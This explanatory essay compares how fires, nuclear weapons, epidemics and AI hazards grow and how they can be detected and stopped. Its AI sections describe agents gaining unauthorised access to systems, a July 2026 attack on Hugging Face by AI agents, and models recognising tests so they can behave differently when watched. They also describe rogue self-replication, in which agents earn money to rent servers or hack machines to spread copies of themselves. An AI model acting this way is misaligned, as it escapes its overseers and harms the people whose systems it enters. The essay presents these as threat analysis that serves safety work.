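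The cube-root rule for blast doesn't apply to fallout, because the wind carries it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes the American Castle Bravo test of 1954. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. By the cube-root rule, that mistake extended the blast radius by only about a third, but fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, all far outside the range of the blast. Soot from burning cities could spread around the world and stay in the air for years if fires lifted it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. Researchers disagree about how much would get that high. An assessor should therefore record separate distances for blast, fallout and soot, with much more uncertainty about the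 soot.

An epidemic runs out of people without immunity. In the simplest model, where everybody mixes evenly, new infections stop rising once a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the population has caught the disease, which is half when R0 is 2. Infections then decline, but people who are already ill keep infecting others, and about 80 per cent of the population eventually catches it.

In a city of a million, one case grows to half a million in about 19 doublings, or roughly six weeks for the influenza in step one. Suppose one infection in a hundred needs a hospital bed and the city has 2,000 beds to spare. The hospitals are full at about 200,000 infections, before a shortage of susceptible people has slowed the outbreak much.

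Distance limits an epidemic only if infected people stay put. Suppose a country cuts the number of infected arrivals by 90 per cent while the outbreak abroad keeps doubling every 2.1 days. Arrivals return to their old level after 3.3 doublings, or one week. With a 99 per cent cut, this takes two weeks. The extra time may be useful, but the cuts only delay the spread.

### Keeping the bomb and removing the scarce material

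Bostrom's paper includes a thought experiment, "easy nukes", that changes just one entry in a nuclear weapon's profile, the materials it requires. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had then found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. The blast and fallout are the same as before, but the materials are now in every house.

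Bostrom considers what Szilard and the American government could have done. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them why. A ban on nuclear physics would leave many unemployed physicists wondering what the secret was, and scientists abroad would discover it anyway. Confiscating the materials would hardly work better, because people need metal, and even if a government banned glass, broken pieces would remain for decades. Bostrom's optimistic scenario still includes abandoned cities, informers and police raids on private homes. In reality, nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no other group has ever had one.

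Bostrom then varies the difficulty. If five semi-skilled people could build a bomb of a few kilotons in a year, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year producing a biological agent that kills billions when released from a single point, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Both attacks take the same resources, but the biological agent reaches far more people. To use invented numbers, if a thousand teams could build a five-kiloton bomb and one in a hundred wanted to use it, the ten bombs would wreck about 44 square kilometres in total. Those attacks would be horrible, but a single team with the biological agent could kill billions.

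How scarce a material has to be therefore depends on how much harm one use of it can do.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) makes three comments on the thought experiment, the first about energy. One kiloton is just over 4 trillion joules. At 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs roughly $50,000. Modern weapons are even cheaper per kiloton. From a published cost for the American B83 bomb, which has a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, Nielsen calculates about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 prices. An assessor who assumed that destroying a city must take an enormous amount of expensive energy would therefore have identified the wrong limit.

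Nielsen also discusses Ted Taylor, an American weapon designer who believed that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium. Nielsen concludes that people are fortunate that plutonium is still hard to make and that governments control it. On this view, the main protection was limited access to plutonium rather than secrecy about design. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, agrees that general nuclear secrets proved impossible to keep, while restricting materials and key components was feasible. He adds that the refining plants are not suitable for other purposes, which makes them easier to single out.

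The third comment explains why the fact that something has never happened in nature is weak evidence that nobody can make it happen. Nielsen points out that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, whereas people who understand the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones. This answers the argument that if a disastrous reaction were easy to start, it would have happened by chance already and nobody would be here to discuss it.

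Nielsen also describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release oxygen, so if someone managed to light a single fire, it could spread across the sands. Oxygen wouldn't limit the fire, although anyone listing its inputs beforehand would have named oxygen as the binding limit. Earth's margin of safety against fire may also be smaller than it looks. Another of his essays, *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, notes that slightly more oxygen in the air would make fires significantly worse and firestorms much more common.

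Sandberg mentions a contrasting case in what is now Gabon, where uranium ore sustained a fission chain reaction with no human help about two billion years ago. Natural uranium then contained around 3 per cent uranium-235. Most of that isotope has since decayed, so the scarcity that protects people from easy nuclear weapons is partly an accident of when humans evolved.

The economist Robin Hanson is unconvinced by the broader worry. In a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he objects that nobody has shown him a data series in which guns, bombs, germs or hacking make mass harm easier for small groups over time. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. This is a fair objection to using easy nukes as a forecast, but it does not affect the narrower lesson that one scarce material can account for most of the difference between nine nuclear states and millions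 of bombers.

### Training a model, running it and copying it

Training an AI model, running it and copying its file require very different amounts of hardware, so each needs its own list of inputs.

Suppose that training a model takes 10^26 arithmetic operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 can do about 10^15 a second, and training uses perhaps 40 per cent of that. The run takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill is about $140 million. Including cooling and the rest of the server, each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the 30,000 chips need 42 megawatts, roughly what 35,000 American homes use. These figures cover only the final run. If experiments take up nine-tenths of research computing, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the full cost is about ten times as high.

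*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow by the end of the decade. Electric power is the tightest limit, at about 2 × 10^29 operations, followed by chip production at 9 × 10^29, training data at 2 × 10^30, and the time signals take to pass between chips at about 3 × 10^31. The estimates are uncertain enough that chips could easily prove a tighter limit than power. Money might also run out before either, since runs on that scale would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Still, the lowest of the four limits is 2,000 times the run in the example above, so a shortage of power is unlikely to stop someone from training a dangerous model with 10^26 or 10^27 operations.

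Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and can run on a server with eight large-memory chips, which rents for around $20 an hour. The 30,000 chips that trained the model could then run 3,750 copies of it, each doing dozens of tasks at once. A model with 70 billion parameters fits on one large chip.

Copying the terabyte file over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, and the 70-billion-parameter file takes under ten minutes. Distance has almost no effect on these times. An agent might also spread without any model file, by copying only the program and instructions that call a model on a company's servers. That requires very little hardware, but the company can close the account.

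### Whether an AI agent could pay for its own copies

Chips limit the number of running copies only if whoever wants more copies can't get more chips. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, considers whether AI agents outside anyone's control could get them. In its scenario, the agents earn money, spend it on computing power and use that to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers, provided the agents were capable enough. It based this on reasoning about markets and chip supplies, so the conclusion depends on how well agents could carry out each step.

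*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that can pay for its own operation without human involvement. An agent that buys computing power with its earnings would no longer depend on any particular user to keep it running.

A population of AI copies grows only if each copy earns more than it costs to run, so its growth has a threshold, much as an epidemic's does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copy needs a server costing $480 a day and earns $400. It can't pay for itself, so the population dies out. If it earns $600, it has $120 a day left over. A new server requires a week's rent in advance, $3,360, so each copy can pay for another after 28 days. Now suppose more efficient software halves the cost of running a copy. The surplus rises to $360, the advance falls to $1,680, and each copy can pay for another in under five days, about six times as fast.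 A modest fall in running costs could therefore greatly speed up the growth of a population only just above the threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in 2025, tests four abilities an AI agent would need to replicate on its own: obtaining a model's weights (its trained parameters), obtaining money or computing power, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there without people regaining control. The institute ran 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, in closed environments that simulated services such as payment processors.

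The best model passed the institute's 50 per cent mark on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. The mark is lenient because it counts a model as successful if at least one of ten attempts works, so a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of single attempts has an even chance of being counted as successful. Models were good at renting suitable computers and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at the identity checks that banks and other financial services use. The institute thought this would make it hard for them to get into the ordinary financial system without human help, but it expected the failure not to last, because image generation had improved since the tests.

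Later results were higher. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at obtaining computing power and money and weakest at setting up copies and keeping them running. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every part in order without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages gets through all of them about 13 per cent of the time. It could try again after a failure, but a failed attempt may alert somebody.

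That judgement dates from 2025, and the later stages have since become less of an obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models can complete a full replication sequence against simple test targets, and that frontier models do so considerably more often. These targets are much easier to attack than well-defended companies, but the result still matters for the list of inputs, because an agent that takes over computers doesn't need to earn money to rent them. It would be limited by the number of poorly protected machines powerful enough to run it.

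The risk also depends on more than ability. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested agents in realistic working situations and found that models with identical success rates at replication could have very different risk profiles. By late 2025, the AI Security Institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being prompted. RepliBench is most informative when a model fails, because an agent that can't do one of the necessary parts of replication probably can't replicate by itself. Passing every part separately would not prove that it could.

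### How quickly the training limit falls

The number of operations required, 10^26 in the training example, keeps falling as software becomes more efficient, so a limit that keeps out everyone except a few large companies today may not do so for long. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, it will be a hundred times lower after ln 100 / ln g years. Estimates of g range from about 3 to about 60.

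The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted passages of text. The researchers started with a standard formula in which a model's error falls as its number of parameters and its amount of training text rise. They then treated each year of progress as if it increased both by a fixed percentage. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about five to 14 months. That is a nearly threefold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes two other figures close to this: a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year based on the prices of open models.

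The sixfold figure is from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that puts models on a common scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. The paper describes its efficiency estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The highest figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the initial training, which Ho and colleagues left out. For each level of ability, it tracks the models that reached that level with the least training computation so far, and measures how fast the computation needed fell. A weighted average over the levels, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives a 60-fold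 fall per year. The median across levels gives a 16-fold fall.

| Fall in training computation per year | Estimate | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years |

At 10^24 operations, the training run needs 300 chips for three months and costs about $1.4 million, even if chips get no cheaper. A small company or some criminal groups could afford that.

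None of these rates deserves much confidence. Ho and colleagues' interval would put the date between about three and eight years away. The MIRI post's forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold, which would put the date between ten and a half months and more than six and a half years away. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, finds that most are several-fold a year, and warns readers not to trust the specific numbers.

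The 60-fold figure is probably too high for this purpose. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on popular tests, and some test answers may have leaked into the training text, so a newer model can match an older one's score without matching its ability. Newer models also use more computing power to reason before they answer, which offsets some of the saving in training and makes computing power a tighter limit on running the model.

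These rates may also not hold for smaller budgets because, as step one mentioned, gains at large scale may be much weaker at small scale. In an extreme case, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that for tiny models trained with about 10^15 operations, all the innovations it tested combined reduced the computing needed by a factor of only about eight. It also attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains at 2023 computing levels, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the switch from an older kind of network called an LSTM to the transformer. If progress comes in jumps like that, the requirement could stay near 10^26 for several years and then drop suddenly, so a steady annual rate would be a poor guide to when the drop will happen.

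Lower costs also increase the number of people who can pay. In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) assume that wealth follows a power law with an exponent of 1.59, a figure for the United States, so that halving a price triples the number of possible buyers. A hundredfold fall in price would then multiply the number of possible buyers by about 1,500. The paper is an unfinished draft, and people who can afford a training run may lack the skill or the wish to do it. Even so, the calculation is useful because it shows how the number of possible buyers can grow by a much larger factor than the price falls.

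Most of those people would never need to train anything, however. According to the AI Security Institute's trends report, the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones had narrowed to between four and eight months by 2025. With time horizons doubling about every four months, the best open-weight model would have roughly a quarter to a half of the leader's horizon. The estimate depends on the tests used to compare the models, and the gap can change with each major release. But even eight months is shorter than the shortest time in the table. Somebody who wants a capability that cost $140 million to train can wait for a well-funded developer to publish a model that has it, then rent a server to run it for $20 an hour. Training costs would again be the binding limit for newcomers only if the developers who can afford them stopped publishing their models.

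## Step three: whether it can be seen in time

A hazard with much room to grow may still do little harm if somebody notices it early. The assessor asks whether the hazard gives a recognisable signal, whether the signal comes before most of the harm, and whether anyone is able to read it. People often call a hazard "detectable" after checking only that a signal exists.

House fires give a good signal in time. The "fast" fire from step one gives off about 95 kilowatts after 45 seconds. If a smoke alarm sounds then, people in a bedroom have about 100 seconds to get out before the room may flash over. The alarm is often the weak point, since about three-fifths of deaths in American home fires happen in homes without a working one.

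Seismometers can record the tremor from an underground nuclear test thousands of kilometres away. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, headed by Robert Floyd, runs over 300 monitoring stations and laboratories in more than 90 countries. In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future*, Floyd (2026) writes that this network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and that it detected every test North Korea declared.

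Smaller explosions are harder to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official put the magnitude at about 2.75. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time of the alleged test. Both were far below the size at which it can identify a nuclear explosion. On-site inspections might settle the matter, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect have not done so, including the United States and China.

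A test gives early warning only if the builder has to run one before using the weapon. The United States tested its plutonium design in New Mexico in July 1945. But it did not fully test the uranium design before dropping that bomb on Hiroshima, so even a perfect seismic network would have given no warning of it.

Uranium enrichment comes earlier, so detecting it can give more warning, but its electricity use has become a much weaker signal. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. The old gaseous diffusion plants used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, while centrifuges use about 50. Spread over a year, the work draws a steady 1.4 megawatts with diffusion and about 30 kilowatts with centrifuges,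 roughly what two dozen American homes use.

Inspectors can also detect enrichment by wiping surfaces inside a plant and analysing microscopic particles of uranium. But they have to know that the plant exists and be allowed in. An Iranian exile group publicly exposed the centrifuge plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors took samples there the next year.

### Infections that spread before symptoms

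Symptoms are an easy sign of infection to notice, but they may appear after the patient has infected other people. Fraser and colleagues' 2004 paper is mainly about how much of this early transmission health workers can tolerate if they rely on isolating the sick.

The paper follows an average infected person from the moment of infection. One curve shows how fast this person infects others as time passes, and the area under it is R0. Another shows the probability that the person has no symptoms yet. Together they give θ, the share of all transmission that comes from people without symptoms, including people who never develop any. Suppose health workers isolate everybody at the moment symptoms appear, and isolation works perfectly. Each case then infects R0 × θ others on average. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1, so the condition is

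θ < 1/R0

With perfect isolation, halving θ therefore reduces spread as much as halving R0. A virus with an R0 of 8 and a θ of 5 per cent leaves 0.4 new infections per case, so isolation can stop it. A virus with an R0 of 2 and a θ of 60 per cent is a quarter as contagious, but it leaves 1.2 new infections per case and keeps spreading.

Real isolation is imperfect. If it prevents a fraction ε of the transmission after symptoms, the number of new infections per case is

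R = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

If R0 is 3 and θ is 20 per cent, perfect isolation reduces R to 0.6, but isolation that is 75 per cent effective reduces it only to 1.2.

Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four infections from published studies. Multiplying them gives the number of infections that perfect isolation would leave:

| Infection | R0 | θ | New infections per case with perfect isolation |
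|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | under 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 0 to 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | below 21, with no lower estimate | 30–50% | 0.6 to 1, if R0 is 2 |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | over 4, if R0 is 5 |

SARS passes this test easily. The amount of virus in patients seems to peak five to ten days after they fall ill, which gives hospitals time to isolate them. Another set of estimates puts R0 as high as 7, but even then each case would infect only 0.77 others. Weaker isolation could still let the disease spread. With an R0 of 4, a θ of 11 per cent and isolation that is 75 per cent effective, each case would infect 1.3 others. The 2003 epidemic killed at least 800 people before health workers stopped it.

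Smallpox passes the test for most of the estimated values of R0 and θ, but fails when both are at their highest. With an R0 of 10 and a θ of 20 per cent, each case infects two others even if isolation is perfect. The result also depends on which symptom prompts isolation. The estimate of θ counts from when the rash appears, but fever comes first, so isolating people when the fever starts would lower θ.

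For influenza, perfect isolation fails if R0 is above 2 with a θ of 50 per cent, or above 3.3 with a θ of 30 per cent. The upper bound of 21 for R0 comes from a 1978 outbreak at a boys' boarding school and is too loose to show whether influenza exceeds these thresholds. But influenza has an incubation period of only about two days and an infectious period of three to four, so someone who feels ill at work and waits until the evening to go home has already lost much of the time available for isolation. Fraser and colleagues expected influenza to be very difficult to control even with 90 per cent effective quarantine and contact tracing.

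People with HIV can infect others for years before they develop AIDS, so waiting for symptoms is almost useless for stopping its spread. The blood test that became available in 1985 let doctors detect the infection in people who had no symptoms.

Any delay in isolating the sick raises θ, because θ counts all infections that happen before isolation. Suppose a person infects others at a steady rate for ten days and falls ill after three. If R0 is 2 and the person is isolated as soon as they fall ill, θ is 30 per cent and each case infects 0.6 others. If they are isolated only on reaching hospital three days later, θ rises to 60 per cent and each case infects 1.2. SARS patients in Hong Kong got to hospital much faster as the epidemic went on, but they still took two days or more.

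Contact tracing can make up for some of this lost time, because it finds infected people before they fall ill. Fraser and colleagues found that when isolation is more than 90 per cent effective, tracing could cut transmission further, by up to a factor of four. In their model, isolation plus tracing would control smallpox even at its highest plausible R0. Tracing adds little if θ is very low, and neither measure does much if θ is very high. These are best-case results, because the model assumes tracers find every contact and people mix evenly.

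### Testing the rule on COVID-19

COVID-19 was a good test of the rule because it appeared 15 years after the paper. *Early Transmission Dynamics in Wuhan, China*, a 2020 analysis of the first 425 cases, estimated R0 at 2.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 3.9. At an R0 of 2.2, perfect isolation works only if θ is below 45 per cent.

*Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (2020) used 77 pairs of people, one of whom had infected the other, and estimated that 44 per cent of transmission happened before the first person had symptoms. At that share, each case would infect 0.97 others even if perfectly isolated once symptoms began, which is just below the threshold of 1 above which an outbreak grows. The interval for the share was 25 to 69 per cent. Isolation would leave 0.35 infections per case at the low ends of this interval and the one for the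 reproduction number, and 2.7 at the high ends.

That study's code also contained an error that silently dropped two data points, as Ashcroft, Huisman and colleagues (2020) found in *COVID-19 infectivity profile correction*. Restoring them hardly changed the share, which became 43.7 per cent (interval 26.4 to 64.5 per cent), but it moved many of the infections to earlier dates. Tracing contacts back to two days before symptoms would catch 98 per cent of the infections that happened before symptoms on the original curve, but 61 per cent on the corrected one. To catch 90 per cent, tracers would have to go back four days. A tracing programme could therefore have been badly designed even with a correct value of θ.

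These shares also leave out infections from people who never develop symptoms. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) includes them, along with infections from contaminated surroundings, and estimates an R0 of 2.0 (1.7 to 2.5) and a θ of 62 per cent (50 to 92). Perfect isolation of people with symptoms would then leave about 1.2 new infections per case, so the epidemic would keep growing.

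In *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021) reached a similar estimate, that 59 per cent of transmission came from people without symptoms. People who later developed symptoms accounted for 35 percentage points, and people who never did accounted for 24. Johansson and colleagues assumed that 30 per cent of infected people never have symptoms and that these people are three-quarters as infectious as the rest. When they varied their assumptions, most combinations still gave at least 50 per cent.

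The main evidence for a lower θ comes from *The unmitigated profile of COVID-19 infectiousness* by Sender, Bar-On and colleagues (2022). They pointed out that once people know about an epidemic, the sick tend to stay at home and infect fewer others. Transmission before symptoms then makes up a larger share of the data, even though the virus hasn't changed. Using only transmission pairs in which the first person fell ill by 17 January 2020, before most countermeasures in China, they estimated that about 20 per cent of transmission came before symptoms, with an interval of 6 to 32 per cent.

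If 24 per cent of transmission also came from people who never had symptoms, as in Johansson and colleagues' main scenario, θ would be about 39 per cent. Perfect isolation would then work only if R0 were below about 2.6. Some early estimates of R0 were much higher, up to 5.7, and at 5.7 even a θ of 20 per cent would be too high for isolation to work.

COVID-19 fits the rule fairly well. For SARS, the share of transmission that occurred before symptoms was less than half the limit for control by perfect isolation, while most estimates for COVID-19 were near or above that limit. Isolation is imperfect in practice. With an R0 of 2.2, a θ of 44 per cent and 90 per cent effective isolation, each case would infect about 1.1 others. However, this is only one disease, and how far it spread also depended on what governments did.

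The estimates also came too late to give much warning. Ferretti and colleagues published theirs on 31 March 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. A rougher signal was available earlier. Ferretti and colleagues note that, after the Wuhan seafood market closed on 1 January, 83 per cent of 240 patients who had not been to any such market reported no contact with anybody who had respiratory symptoms. Some may have forgotten or failed to notice a contact's symptoms, but probably not nearly all of them.

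When the obvious signal comes late, searching for the hazard directly helps. *Interventions targeting nonsymptomatic cases can be important to prevent local outbreaks* (Lovell-Read, Funk and colleagues, 2020) models the chance that an infected traveller starts a local outbreak. In the main scenario, R0 was 3 and health workers isolated infected people without symptoms at only a tenth of the rate for those with symptoms. With limited resources, the best plan was still almost always to put some effort into finding each group, rather than looking only for people with symptoms, who were easier to find.

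### What AI gives off at each stage

Signals of an AI system can appear when a company builds the data centre or trains the model, when somebody copies the model, and when an agent starts acting on its own. These signals differ greatly in how early they appear and who can see them.

| Stage | Main signal | Who can see it | Typical time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | construction, power connections, chip orders | governments, suppliers, anyone with satellite images | a year or more |
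| A large training run | electricity use, network traffic, chip records | the operator, and outsiders with access | months |
| Copying a model | outgoing data | whoever holds the file | minutes to hours |
| An agent acting on its own | activity logs, then damage | the operator, then the victims | sometimes none before harm |

Large data centres are hard to hide. The 30,000 chips in step two's example draw 42 megawatts, and nearly all of it leaves the building as heat. Freitas proposed looking for the same kind of signal to detect self-replicating nanomachines. But an outside observer can only tell how much computing the site could do, not whether the chips are training a new model or running 3,750 copies of an old one.

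Finding out what the chips are doing requires access. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally store a snapshot of the model's parameters. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a history of the training run that matches the snapshots. The inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run to verify the history.

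Random sampling works well for detecting large runs. If a developer secretly uses 30,000 out of a million registered chips, a random sample of 100 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the secret run needs only 300 chips, the chance falls to 3 per cent, and inspectors would have to examine about 10,000 chips for a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that every chip used keeps a usable record and that none is missing from the register.

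*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to verify compliance with rules covering thousands of advanced chips. It concludes that governments could eventually use six largely independent methods. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A developer would have to defeat all six to cheat. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices, so this is still mostly a plan.

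For now, outsiders mostly rely on developers to report their own training runs. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that a model will pass that level. These notices don't reveal runs by companies that choose not to comply.

Training will also become harder to detect as software becomes more efficient. The estimates in step two suggest that the example run could need a hundred times less computation in one to four years. It would then draw only 420 kilowatts and fit inside an ordinary commercial building. Uranium enrichment became harder to detect in a similar way when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to recognize because it uses much of its computing to generate trial answers, which can look from outside like a model serving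 customers.

Copying leaves much less time, a little over two hours for the terabyte file in step two. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold such a file to 10 megabits a second, stealing it takes nine days, which gives security staff a better chance of noticing. Once the file is outside, though, a copy running on a rented server looks much like any other customer's work. Downloading an open-weight model is legal and routine, so there is no theft to notice.

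An agent acting on its own leaves traces in the logs of the company whose servers it uses, but somebody has to read them in time. The self-supporting copy from step two needs 28 days to pay for another, so it never does if the hosting company notices it and closes its account within three weeks. If lower running costs cut that interval to under five days, three weeks is enough for four rounds of copying, and one copy becomes 16 before the company acts, much as a disease can spread before symptoms appear.

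### Delay in noticing and delay in telling

An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of the delays in practice. AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report".

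The other incident took much longer to discover. In June an AI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company responsible learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. It therefore took the company at least a month, and possibly three, to notice the access, and between ten days and nearly six weeks more to tell the government.

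Delays in noticing an event and delays in reporting it have different causes. A company that notices late needs better logs, or more people and software to read them. A company that knows but hasn't told anyone may be checking the facts, worrying about its reputation or unsure whom to call, and better monitoring won't fix those problems. Measuring only the total time from the event to the public announcement would hide which delay is longer.

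Public health has dealt with the same problem. The first known SARS cases occurred in southern China in November 2002, and doctors saw signs of the outbreak months before the Chinese government reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003. The revised International Health Regulations, which countries adopted in 2005, require a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency.

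A few similar rules apply to AI. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so an agent could get into a system it shouldn't without the developer having to report it. The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident, so they don't make discovery any faster.

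Two incidents are too few to give a reliable average delay, and the sample is biased because it includes only intrusions that somebody eventually noticed. An intrusion from June that nobody has found by October isn't in the data, so typical delays may be longer than in the known cases.

### When a model can recognise the test

Developers try to get an earlier signal by testing models before release. For instance, they might give a model a chance to steal a password or disable its own monitoring and see what it does. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, but a model may detect that a situation looks artificial and behave differently. Researchers who have measured this ability to recognize tests, called evaluation awareness, have generally found it to be higher in newer and more capable models.

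A passed test can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the test. In an invented example, one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and a test detects it in 90 per cent of those models, with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 45 per cent of them, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to nearly 6 per cent. The developer can't tell from a pass which of these chances applies.

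From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls while the test ran. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and published their results in 2014. Engineers wrote that software to cheat, whereas an AI model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

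Developers can also monitor models in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. But the model is then already working with real people and systems, so developers may detect problems only after harm has begun. More realistic tests could reveal problems earlier, though developers will have to keep improving them as models get better at spotting tests. Conversely, a model may mistake a real computer system for a test and do things there that it would otherwise avoid.

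## Step four: whether it can be stopped, and by what means

Noticing a hazard early is useful only if somebody can act in the time left. A hazard with a doubling time T grows during a response delay D by a factor of

2^(D/T)

The formula gives a deadline. Suppose influenza cases double every 2.1 days, a city notices the outbreak at 50 cases, and its health workers can handle up to 1,000. A 20-fold increase takes 4.3 doublings, so they have about nine days. Doubling the number of health workers would extend the deadline by one doubling time, or 2.1 days. Starting 2.1 days sooner would help as much and probably cost less. An assessor should therefore look for slow steps in a response before recommending a larger one.

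This formula works only for exponential growth. In the t-squared fire from step one, the effect of a delay depends on when it begins. A 135-second delay lets the fire grow 16-fold if the delay begins 45 seconds after the fire takes hold, but only about twofold if it begins after five minutes.

### Why operators can steer a reactor but not a bomb

Reactors and bombs both rely on fission chain reactions, but operators can adjust a reactor while it runs because a few of its neutrons arrive late. When a nucleus splits, it releases more than 99 per cent of the neutrons almost immediately, and these are called prompt neutrons. The fragments of the nucleus release the rest, called delayed neutrons, as they decay. For uranium-235, delayed neutrons make up 0.65 per cent of the total and take 12.5 seconds to appear on average, according to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*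 (1993). In the handbook's example, a generation of prompt neutrons takes 50 millionths of a second. Including the delayed neutrons raises the average generation time to 0.0813 seconds, about 1,600 times as long.

Suppose k, the multiplication factor, rises from 1 to 1.001. If all the neutrons were prompt, the reactor's power would double every 0.035 seconds, but because some are delayed, it doubles roughly once a minute. If the control rods take two seconds to drop into the core, the power rises by 2 or 3 per cent in that time. Without the delayed neutrons, it would in theory rise by a factor of about 2 × 10^17.

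Delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while the chain reaction depends on them to continue. If k exceeds 1 by more than their share of all the neutrons, prompt neutrons can sustain the chain by themselves, and engineers call the reactor prompt critical. In an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency, k is 1.012 and a prompt generation lasts 60 millionths of a second. Prompt neutrons alone would increase the power more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500-million-fold in a tenth, too fast for any operator to respond.

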